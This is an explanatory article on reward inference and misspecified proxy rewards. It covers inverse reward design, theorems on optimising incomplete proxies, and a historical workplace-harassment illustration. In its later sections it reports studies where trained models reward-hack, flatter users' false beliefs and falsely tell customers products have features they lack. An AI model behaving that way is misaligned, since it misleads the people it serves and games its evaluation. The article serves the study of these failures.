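# Reward inference when the designer's features leave something out

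## Rewards, features and the ways a consideration can be missing

A reward function is a rule that turns what an AI agent does into a number, and the agent chooses its behaviour to make that number large. A designer usually writes this rule by listing the aspects of a situation that seem to matter, deciding how much each should count, and leaving out the rest, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because the rest never came to mind. Reward inference is a family of methods in which the agent treats the written rule, or a person's behaviour, as evidence about what people want. These methods differ a good deal in what they can do about an omission, and explaining the differences requires some exact terms.

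The standard reward is a weighted sum:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature, a measured aspect of the situation such as distance travelled or type of terrain. Each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. For example, a robot crossing a park might earn 20 points for reaching the target, lose 1 for each step, and lose another 2 for each square of grass. A route of eight steps along dirt paths scores 20 − 8 = 12. A shortcut of five steps, three of them on grass, scores 20 − 5 − 6 = 9, so the robot takes the dirt paths. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and the policy that maximises this reward avoids grass unless crossing it saves enough steps.

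*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses lava, "for dramatic effect", as an example of something a robot's designer did not plan for. The designer, Alice, expects only grass and dirt, and the reward she writes for them is the proxy reward. The true reward would express what she, or the people affected, want; whether it also includes things that nobody yet recognises is disputed. The two rewards can agree perfectly on grass and dirt. Then a new four-step route appears, with two squares of lava on it. The proxy has no penalty for lava and gives the route 16 points, the best score so far. A true reward that subtracted 100 points for each square of lava would give it −184.

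### Learning weights from what people do

An agent that does not take the proxy as final has to consider several rewards at once. Its hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it treats as possible. It starts with a probability for each (the prior) and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in:

P(w | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | w) × P(w)

The more likely a set of weights makes the evidence, the more probability that set gains. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. The evidence may be a demonstration, a correction, an order or, in inverse reward design, the proxy reward that the designer wrote.

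To apply the rule, the agent needs a model of how a person with given wants behaves. The simplest model is a perfectly rational person who always picks the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the truth for good. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, therefore also use a noisily rational person, for whom better choices are exponentially more likely:

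P(choice) ∝ exp(Q / β)

Here Q is the total reward the choice leads to, given good play afterwards, and β is the amount of noise. As β shrinks towards zero, the person becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, the choices become random. *Inverse Reward Design* uses β in the opposite sense, so a high β there means a careful designer. A person who wants what Alice's proxy describes prefers the dirt route to the short cut by 3 points. With β = 1, they take the dirt route about 20 times as often as the short cut, since e³ is roughly 20. With β = 3, they take it only about 2.7 times as often.

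Suppose the agent then watches somebody walk straight across the grass. If the penalty for grass is really 2 a square, the chance of that was 1 in 21. If there is no penalty, the short cut scores 15 against 12, and the chance was 20 in 21. An agent that had thought the two hypotheses equally probable now gives the second a probability of about 95%. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup so that it stays clear of a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could equally conclude that the person likes cups upright or likes curved paths.

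Designers use a short list of features because it reduces the number of explanations the agent must consider, but it also limits what the agent can ever learn. Bobu and colleagues describe any finite set of features as a truncation of the infinite set needed to span every possible reward, and they point out that the limit holds whether the agent combines its features by simple addition or with a neural network. A network can transform the features it receives, but it cannot recover a distinction that those features omit. The alternative is to learn from the raw state, meaning everything the sensors record. The designer then doesn't have to list features, but the agent needs far more demonstrations, and more varied ones.

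### What the agent can represent

A consideration can be missing in at least three ways, though people tend to speak as if there were only one. The robot and lava in Lavaland, a small simulated world built by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, can illustrate all three.

In one version, the robot has a lava indicator, a feature equal to 1 on lava and 0 elsewhere. Alice never tested the robot near lava, so the indicator read 0 throughout, and the robot would have behaved the same in the test whether the lava weight was −100, 0 or +50. The posterior on that weight therefore equals the prior. Lava here is an *unweighted feature*, meaning that the agent can represent it in its reward function but has learned nothing about how much weight to give it.

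The more realistic version has no lava indicator. Each type of terrain produces its own distribution of sensor readings, with fifty numbers per square, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. No single number indicates lava, but lava's readings have a different average from those of grass or dirt. Some settings of the weights therefore give lava a low score while still scoring the familiar terrains much as Alice wanted. Those settings are in the hypothesis space, and the tests provided no evidence against them. Lava is now a *latent consideration*, meaning that it has no feature of its own but affects the raw observations, and some reward in the hypothesis space depends on that effect.

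The paper also mentions a version that was not built. If the robot received each square only as a colour, in red, green and blue values, then probably no reward in its hypothesis space would come close to the true one. To see why, suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and the target is yellow, which is full red plus full green. The proxy in the fifty-number experiment gave the target +1 and grass −0.2. To match those scores, the green weight must be −0.2 and the red weight must be 1.2, because the two must add up to 1. Lava then scores 1.2, which is more than the target. More evidence about grass and targets would only make the agent surer of this. Lava has become an *unrepresented consideration*, one that no reward in the hypothesis space can express. When the true reward lies outside the hypothesis space, the general term is misspecification.

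The camera's colour readings distinguish lava from everything else, so the fault lies in the set of rewards the agent can build from those readings. The same lava would become latent if the agent could use a reward that treats red without green differently from red with green, and it would become an unweighted feature if an indicator for it were added.

### What any person can state

Alice knows that lava is bad for robots and would have said so if asked, but she forgot about it when designing her robot's reward. Much of the technical literature works with omissions of this kind, so an agent's lack of a feature for something doesn't mean that nobody has thought of it.

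The philosopher Miranda Fricker has studied the human side of this problem, which she calls hermeneutical injustice. It affects people who cannot make an important experience understood, sometimes even to themselves, because their group has had too little part in shaping shared concepts. *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) orders the cases by how widely the experience is understood. In the minimal case, Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is being stalked by a religious fanatic. He understands this completely and could explain it to nearly anyone, but the police form has no box for it. In midway cases, a whole community understands something that outsiders do not. Fricker's example is the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain, who saw their situation as a question of citizenship while the white majority thought in terms of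 acceptance and rejection. In maximal cases, the person cannot make proper sense of the experience even in private.

Only the most extreme case is an *unarticulated consideration*, something that matters but that no one can yet state. In the other cases somebody can state it, and a designer who asked the right people would find out. Joe's case shows that a consideration can be missing from the features even when someone can state it. He can describe his trouble clearly, but the police form is a list of features that doesn't include it. The reverse is also possible, since a set of records can contain traces of something that nobody has words for.

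### A workplace around 1970

That last combination is the hard one for reward inference. In an imagined example, a large employer around 1970 installs an agent that assigns staff to shifts, departments and supervisors. Its reward has three features, with positive weights on output and attendance and a negative weight on pay costs. In many of the workplaces it schedules, supervisors and customers press women for sex, grope them, and punish those who refuse. The practice is common and has no name. Can a given method of reward inference represent concern for this practice, and if so, on what evidence?

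The example is based on the history of Carmita Wood, Fricker's maximal case. In Fricker's account, which draws on a memoir by Susan Brownmiller, Wood's treatment at work in late-sixties America upset, intimidated and confused her, but she sensed that none of these descriptions captured it. She found a group of women, and by talking together they arrived at the label "sexual harassment".

The date is some years too early. The historian Carrie Baker (2005) writes in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* that the group formed around Wood's case in the spring of 1975. Wood was 44, a mother of four and an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University. The strain of fending him off made her physically ill. Cornell turned down her request for a transfer, according to Time, and she resigned and was then refused unemployment benefit. She took the matter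 to a programme at the university where Lin Farley, a journalist and activist, had taught a course on women and work the previous autumn. By comparing experiences, Farley's class had already discovered that each of them had left or lost a job because of men's behaviour. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, coined the term while preparing publicity for a public meeting on 4 May 1975, which 275 women attended.

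It is harder to tell how far Wood lacked understanding rather than an audience. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), a surviving piece of publicity, quotes her listing "pinching, rubbing, leering" and calling such conditions as intolerable as poor lighting or bad ventilation. Her statement is lucid, but she made it after talking with the group. Other women had gone to court before the term existed. Baker dates the first written ruling to August 1974, and three of the six plaintiffs in the leading early cases were Black women whose knowledge of race discrimination helped them see sexual coercion as discrimination too. Five of the six trial courts ruled against the claim, and judges dismissed the problem as personal and isolated.

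So people had words for the separate acts, but most lacked the category that joined those acts and placed them among the conditions of work. In the transcript of Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), Farley tells the meeting that until the group began comparing cases, she would probably have blamed each one on an isolated nasty man, and Wood says, "I thought I was alone." People who lack a category do not necessarily accept the prevailing account of what is happening to them. Lobo (2022) argues in *Speaking Silences* that they can resist it before any alternative is available. "Unarticulated" is therefore a fairly good approximation for 1970, though it fits the pattern better than it fits any single incident.

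A harm can leave evidence even when its victims have no word for it. At the meeting Louisa, aged eighteen, described serving beer in a delicatessen to students who jeered at her. She did not recognise what was wrong at the time, but thought "This job makes me uptight", quit, and took up housecleaning to avoid the public. Connie Korbel, a waitress whose employer kept pressuring her, had headaches and felt sick on the nights she worked for him, and the bartenders invented car trouble so that she could leave the building. Lou, a mail-room clerk, lost her temper with a boss who kept touching her. He put a letter in her file calling her a poor worker, and she eventually resigned.

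Complaints were much weaker evidence. In August 1975, Enid Nemy's *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work* reported on a questionnaire from the Cornell group. Over 70% of respondents had experienced some form of harassment, and about a third said they had ignored it or pretended it was not happening. Only 185 people responded, and some had come to a meeting on the subject, so the 70% can't be generalised to the whole workforce. But the organisers knew of no earlier data.

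For the scheduling agent, the level depends on which records it keeps and which rewards it can consider. If it works only from totals of output, attendance and pay, harassment is unrepresented. If it keeps resignations, sick days and transfer requests by person, date and supervisor, and can consider rewards that depend on patterns among them, harassment may be latent, mixed in with the other reasons people leave a job. Louisa's record, if the delicatessen kept one, would have looked like that of any seventeen-year-old who left after a month or two. Categories that are too coarse can remove the evidence altogether, as the colour values did with lava. The New York State unemployment service had Wood's reasons for leaving but classed them as "personal".

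## What optimisation does to considerations the reward omits

An agent has a reason to give up something its designer left out of the reward when it can get more of what the reward counts in exchange. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a simple world in which this exchange is almost always possible, and worked out when it makes people worse off.

### A world with a shared budget

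The state of this world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people want more of. True utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, such as money or attention, so they can't all increase without limit. A cost function C, which also rises with every attribute, represents this limit and must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

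The designer gives the agent a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the others unmentioned. They assume almost nothing about how the agent moves through the possible states, except that it eventually maximises the proxy. The agent takes the proxy as final and does no reward inference, so it makes no difference here whether an omission is unweighted, latent or unrepresented.

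By Theorem 1, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in any state where the process settles. To see why, suppose the agent has settled at a state where one unmentioned attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute a little leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources, which the agent can spend on an attribute the proxy counts, raising the proxy. So the state was not the best one for the proxy, and the agent would not have settled there. This argument holds however much people value the unmentioned attribute.

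Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't necessarily bad. Neth (2026) gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two attributes, x and y, that can add up to at most 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the agent ends at x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximises true utility.

### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommendation system whose designers value four things: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100, and none can be negative. Revenue is easy to measure, and engagement quality can be measured with some effort, so the proxy is A + B.

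Suppose the system starts with a simple chronological feed, high in diversity and well-being. One path it could take is this:

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, a small rise in A lowers C by only a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5), C falls by as much as A rises, and true utility is at its maximum. By (7, 7, 1, 1), C falls seven times as much as A rises. From there to the end of the path, the proxy rises by 0.14 while true utility falls by 1.86. A designer who watched only the proxy would see it rise the whole way. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true utility ended below its starting level whichever pair of attributes the proxy contained.

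### How far utility can fall

In the example, utility rises and then falls, but the fall stops at 14.1. Theorem 2 concerns losses without limit, and its main condition is compactness. Roughly, this means that for any level of utility, however low, the set of states that are affordable and at least that good, ignoring the floors, doesn't go on for ever in any direction. Any state far enough away is therefore either unaffordable or worse than that level.

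If compactness holds for every level of utility, then for any level and any unmentioned attribute there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below. Conversely, if compactness fails, an agent can maximise some proxy while true utility keeps returning to a certain level. Compactness is plausible where each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine benefit and resource use in a quantity they call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resources used to increase an attribute slightly.

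Another of Neth's examples shows the effect of the floor. Happiness (x) and beauty (y) are subject to the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. If the floor for beauty is 0, happiness and utility both end at about 4.25. If the floor is −10, happiness rises to 4.32 and utility falls to about −5.7. The agent gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 of happiness, and with a floor of −100 it would give up a hundred for practically the same gain. Lowering the floor would not by itself have this effect on the recommender. Its constraint squares diversity, so −3 uses up as much of the limit as 3, and the agent gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. For the effect to occur, the amount counted against the limit would also have to keep falling as diversity dropped below zero, as the theorem assumes.

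Neth objects to compactness as an account of when proxies fail because it doesn't guarantee any loss unless the floors are low. In the version with floors at zero, a world that starts at (2, 2), with utility 4, ends up slightly better off. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can clearly do harm even with such a limit.

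Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is easier to check against ordinary judgement. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than before. The condition is sufficient for this loss but not necessary. The recommender fails it at (1, 1, 7, 7), because a system with no diversity could still reach a utility of 17.3, yet optimising the proxy A + B leads to a loss.

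Actual Balance can hold even when nobody can name the attribute. In 1970, many women had little freedom from sexual coercion at work, but they could have had less. If no gain in output would have made up for reducing that freedom to the minimum, then the condition held, five years before the term "sexual harassment" existed. This assumes that true utility includes things nobody has yet articulated.

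### Remedies and what they need

A reward that includes every attribute people value can still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies of this kind, which increase with every valued attribute. They proved that for any point on the frontier, where one attribute can rise only if another falls, some such proxy leads there, even if people would hate the result. In the recommender, a proxy that weights A and B a hundred times as heavily as C and D ends with C and D at 0.07 each. The proof shows that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't indicate how likely training is to produce one.

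Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose other remedies, still assuming compactness and adding some conditions on the shapes of U and C. One is to hold the unmentioned attributes fixed. If the proxy also values the mentioned attributes correctly given those fixed levels, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But there may be little to gain. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, and the agent can't improve on A = B = 1 with the remaining 2. The remedy also assumes that an agent can avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Impact penalties attempt this by discouraging changes to the world in general. If the employer of 1970 had applied this remedy successfully, harassment would have stayed at its existing level.

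A person could instead update the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the agent off. This isn't enough if the agent might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before the first check, in which case the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient agent, one that takes resources from unmentioned attributes only to use them on mentioned ones. They then prove that optimising a proxy containing the attributes with the highest sensitivity improves true utility within some distance of the current state. In the recommender, those attributes are A and B at the start. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the person has to stop the agent. The agent must also move slowly enough for the person to react, and must not interfere with the person's changes.

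Combining the two remedies gives the best result in theory, but it requires the assumptions of both. After each interval, the person chooses a new proxy containing only the attributes to which their utility is most and least sensitive, and the agent holds everything else fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the agent could trade C for A until both are 5, then do the same with D and B, reaching the optimum.

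Updating the proxy depends on a person who knows which attributes matter most now, including those the current proxy omits. Neth points out that this amounts to measuring every attribute and true utility, and that someone who could do so would hardly need a proxy. The problem is worse when nobody has articulated the consideration. For example, a manager revising the scheduling agent's reward in 1970 would have had to put freedom from harassment near the top of a list on which it had never appeared.

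Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse, even if nobody can say how. Louisa's thought that her job made her "uptight" is a judgement of that kind, and she could make it without the concept she lacked. But someone would have had to ask her, and then connect her answer to the agent. Neth concedes that the harm may be delayed or have other causes, and that people often can't tell whether true utility is rising or falling.

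### When the assumptions do not hold

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on the shared constraint. If lowering an unmentioned attribute frees nothing that the agent can use, the agent has no incentive to lower or protect it, so the outcome depends on how the agent happens to pursue the attributes its reward includes. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some budget always exists, because every agent has finite computation. Their agent also retains some concern for unscored qualities, so it neglects them but does not necessarily abandon them. Suppose two qualities matter equally, only one earns a score, half of the agent's motivation comes from the score, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The agent then puts 20% of its effort into the unscored quality, where 50% would be best.

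Attributes can also rise together. Harassment causes resignations and sick days, so an agent rewarded for attendance would tend to keep someone like Connie Korbel, who felt ill on the nights she worked for one man, off his shifts. This gives workers some protection, but the agent could get the same attendance by sending him women who can't afford to miss work. Neth suspects that many correlations break in this way once an agent optimises hard. Wang and Huang likewise argue, in a short passage without a separate proof, that correlation reduces the neglect of omitted attributes but does not remove it.

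Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, have a more exact result, and it allows an unscored quality to improve. They consider a language model trained to maximise a reward r, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. For weak optimisation, the change in any other quality g is approximately

change in g ≈ strength of optimisation × Cov(g, r)

where the covariance, Cov(g, r), measures how far g and r rise and fall together across the original model's responses. The quality improves if the covariance is positive and deteriorates if it is negative. To test this, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief, and had public reward models score responses that agreed with the user and responses that corrected them. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. They then drew several responses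 to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The more responses they drew, the more often the winner agreed with the false belief on those questions, and the less often on the others.

Weak optimisation may therefore do no harm, and in the recommender any stopping point before (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves people better off than at the start. For this reason, Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as an agent that picks from the top tenth of actions as ranked by its proxy. But the effects of weak optimisation are a poor guide to those of strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that a few responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues derived for how true reward changes when a system selects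 outputs by an imperfect proxy: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

### Measurements with learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 experiments on language models made this rise and fall a standard picture. They optimised against learned reward models of several sizes and, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, checked the results with a separate reference reward model. The learned score kept climbing while the reference score peaked and then fell. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slowed this, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helped less than the one before. The reference was also a learned model, so the experiments could not have detected damage to a quality that both models missed.

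More recent studies measure particular qualities that the reward omits. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on a reward learned from how satisfied simulated customers were straight after the conversation. They scored each customer's true outcome as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable item at the lowest price. Satisfaction rose throughout training while the average outcome fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. When the evaluators saw a simulated outcome before rating the chatbot, both measures improved. This approach works if the harm shows up in the outcome and the evaluator recognises it as harm.

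Liang, Hu and colleagues found in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) that the same kind of training made an assistant less honest. When the assistant had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal estimates of the truth had apparently not got much worse, but its claims depended on them far less.

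Optimisation doesn't always damage what the reward omits. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users, without a learned reward model. The harmful behaviour they looked for increased in nine of ten comparisons. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for one model, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, although its posts had also become more popular.

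True success can rise along with the harm. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several, using a learned reward model that scores camera images. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of failures in which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical robot, training with the learned reward model raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

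This mechanism differs from the shared budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's world. Most of the untrained robot's attempts achieved little and scored badly, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well. Training therefore replaced poor attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues removed most of the effect by redrawing the images so that every object the instruction did not name appeared in its original place, and moving one earned nothing. The repair needed no labelled examples of failure, but someone had to notice that the robot was opening the wrong drawer.

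## Inferring the intended reward from the reward that was written

Most of the repairs described so far begin when a person notices damage. Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Lavaland to test, is meant to work before that point. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments where the designer tested it. If those tests could not have shown whether some part of the reward was right, the agent stays uncertain about that part.

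People interpret each other's words in a similar way. A listener who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An agent can likewise compare the proxy Alice wrote with the ones she didn't choose. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described this as a way to follow instructions well. Someone who doesn't know what circumstances the boss had in mind will misjudge what the boss's stated goals require.

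### From a proxy to a posterior

The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a proxy reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. In Hadfield-Menell's example on AXRP, a company builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms, and roboticists adjust a tidying robot's reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. The final reward is good evidence of what the company wants in those rooms, but not of what it wants when the robot meets something they did not contain.

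Let w be a candidate for the true weights and w̃ the weights in the proxy. The agent plans with w̃ on the training map and records the average total of each feature, written φ̃. The chance that a designer who wants w would write w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w·φ̃ is the true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces, and β is higher for a more careful designer. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ′) over every proxy the designer might have written, where φ′ stands for the totals that each of those proxies would produce. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over true rewards:

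P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

For a worked example, take a training map with only the two routes from the park: eight steps along dirt, or five steps with three of them on grass. Reaching the target is worth 20 points and each step costs 1. Suppose Alice has to choose between a proxy that subtracts 2 for each square of grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, and a proxy with no grass penalty, which sends it across the grass. She writes the first. With β = 1, two hypotheses about what she really wants compare as follows:

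| True grass weight | True reward of dirt route | True reward of short cut | Chance that she writes the first proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 | 9 | 95% |
| 0 | 12 | 15 | 5% |

An agent that began with even odds now assigns 95% probability to the hypothesis that she dislikes grass. It would have learned exactly as much from watching her walk the dirt route.

Now suppose the true reward also has a lava weight of −100, 0 or +100, each with a prior probability of one third. Neither route touches lava, so the lava weight does not affect the true reward of either one. The dirt route, for example, always earns 20 − 8 + 0 × (lava weight) = 12. Alice is therefore equally likely to write her proxy under all three lava weights, and each keeps its probability of one third.

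When the robot later meets the four-step route across two squares of lava, that route is worth −184, 16 or 216 under the three hypotheses. The average is 16, more than the 12 points for the dirt route, so a robot that maximises average reward drives into the lava, as would one that takes the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans for the worst of the rewards it still considers possible, so it keeps to the dirt. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same contrast in a small grid with one unknown tile. The agent crosses the tile when it plans on average reward and goes round it when it penalises uncertainty.

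The robot's beliefs about lava thus come entirely from its prior. A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked how to choose that prior, while granting that no answer would suit every case. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that they had used a bell curve out of laziness. With that prior, the robot had no more reason to expect lava than a magic carpet that would carry it straight to the gold. A better prior, he said, would make catastrophes more likely than windfalls.

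### What drops out of the formula

The lava weight drops out because every route has the same amount of lava, which happens to be zero. Both routes in the example also end at the target, so the target's weight drops out too. Alice's proxy therefore gives the agent no evidence about whether she values the target at 20 points or 1,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to a feature throughout the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged.

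The agent can even discard something the designer wrote on purpose, because the proxy enters the formula only through the behaviour it produces in training. Suppose Alice had remembered lava and given it a weight of −100, but had not put any on the training map. Her robot would behave in training exactly as before, so the agent would treat her −100 as no more informative than a 0. She would have to add lava to the map for the agent to take the −100 into account. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell recommends this step to any designer who realises that the training environment lacks something the robot will meet. He also points out that the model leaves out a potentially large source of information, because people choose test environments partly to show what they think is important.

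### Two ways to shorten the calculation

Z(w) keeps the agent from favouring rewards just because they score everything highly. If the target were worth 1,000 points instead of 20, exp(w·φ̃) would be larger by a factor of e⁹⁸⁰, but every term in Z(w) would grow by the same factor, so the two changes would cancel. Without Z(w), the agent would conclude that Alice values the target as highly as the prior allows.

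In the example, Z(w) has two terms, one for each proxy Alice might have written. A real designer can choose any combination of weights, so Z(w) has infinitely many terms, and to compute each one the agent must work out how it would behave under that proxy. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable. Standard sampling methods avoid computing the posterior's own normalising constant, which is the same for every w, but the agent must still account for Z(w) because it changes with w.

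Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a limited sample of proxies, plans for each of them, and adds up only those terms. They found it helped to include the behaviour that w would produce. This makes sense, because that behaviour is about the best available by the standard of w. If the sample contained only poor proxies, Alice's could look like an excellent choice for someone who wanted w when it was only better than the rest.

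The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·φ̃) / Σ exp(w·φ(route))]^β

This is the formula for inverse reinforcement learning from β demonstrations. The agent works out how it would behave under the proxy on the training map, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations. A larger β means more trust in the designer. In the example, one demonstration gives odds of about 20 to 1 that Alice dislikes grass, and three give odds of about 8,000 to 1, a probability of 99.99%.

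### The Lavaland experiments

The training map in Lavaland was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so dirt and grass kept their 70:30 ratio. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots that inferred the reward with a robot that took the proxy literally, and measured the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava square.

They began with two versions in which simple indicators told the robot what kind of terrain it was on. In one, lava was an unweighted feature, as in the worked example. The other modeled reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, so nothing showed which one the reward should depend on. On the test map, the first sensor registered lava as grass and the second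 registered it as target. A robot whose proxy relied on the second sensor would head for the lava. The inferring robot considered it just as likely that Alice had meant the first sensor, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

In both versions, the robots that inferred the intended reward were caught by the trap less often than the robot that took the written reward literally. But the proxies in these versions were random sets of weights, so the experiments did not test how people write rewards.

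In the two harder versions, lava had no indicator of its own and could be detected only from the fifty sensor readings. For the raw-observation proxy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target and fitted weights on the readings so that dirt scored about 0.1, grass −0.2 and target 1. The examples included no lava, so its score under those weights was left to chance. The inferring robot still avoided lava about as well as it had with an indicator, because weights that gave lava a low score explained the training behaviour just as well as Alice's did.

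In the last version, Alice trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned reward weights to those labels. Every method did much worse. The classifier has to give lava one of the three labels, and a single lava square mislabelled as a target is enough to attract a robot that takes the reward literally. If the classifier mislabelled one lava square in five this way, for instance, a map with ten lava squares would contain at least one false target 89% of the time.

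The inferring robot was still looking for weights on the fifty raw readings, but the behaviour it had to explain came from planning on labels, which are not a weighted sum of readings. It had to find weights that reproduced the behaviour and determine how far those weights could vary without changing it. With the raw-observation proxy, the first task was easy because Alice's own weights had the right form.

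### Why fifty readings worked and three colours would not

The success with latent lava depends on how lava's readings relate to those of the terrains seen in training. If every square showed exactly the average readings for its terrain, any route's reward in training would depend on the fifty weights only through the scores for dirt, grass and target. Training could determine at most those three scores, leaving the weights free to vary in at least forty-seven directions. If no weighted mixture of the other three terrains' readings can reproduce lava's, some of that freedom affects lava's score, and the robot stays uncertain about it. Real squares vary around their averages, which gives the robot somewhat more information, but the same principle applies.

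With three colour values there may be no freedom left, as in the earlier example, where the scores for grass and the target fixed lava's score at 1.2. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the method can't perform well unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

Theoretical work on language models makes a similar geometric assumption. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses systems that generate several responses and keep the one that scores best on a proxy reward. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward agree along a few directions in feature space and may differ by any amount along the others. In this setting, pessimism about unfamiliar responses can help, provided that the features capture what makes a response bad.

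### Asking about second-best behaviour

A finished proxy reward is mainly evidence of which training behaviour the designer liked best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses a flight-booking agent to show how much this can leave unknown. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first proxy counts only the price, so the agent picks a $6 flight, though she would rather have the $7 nonstop. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks the $7 flight, and she thinks the proxy is finished. It still has no penalty for overnight flights, because that omission alone never caused a mistake in training, and the agent buys a cheap overnight ticket on its next job.

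Unlike lava, overnight flights were available in training, but nobody had compared them with anything because they were not the best choice. The agent can get that comparison by asking a well-chosen question. It offers Alice two reward functions that both ignore stops, one leading to an overnight flight for $6 and the other to a daytime flight for $8. She would not normally want either flight, but she picks the reward function that leads to the daytime one, so the agent learns that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her.

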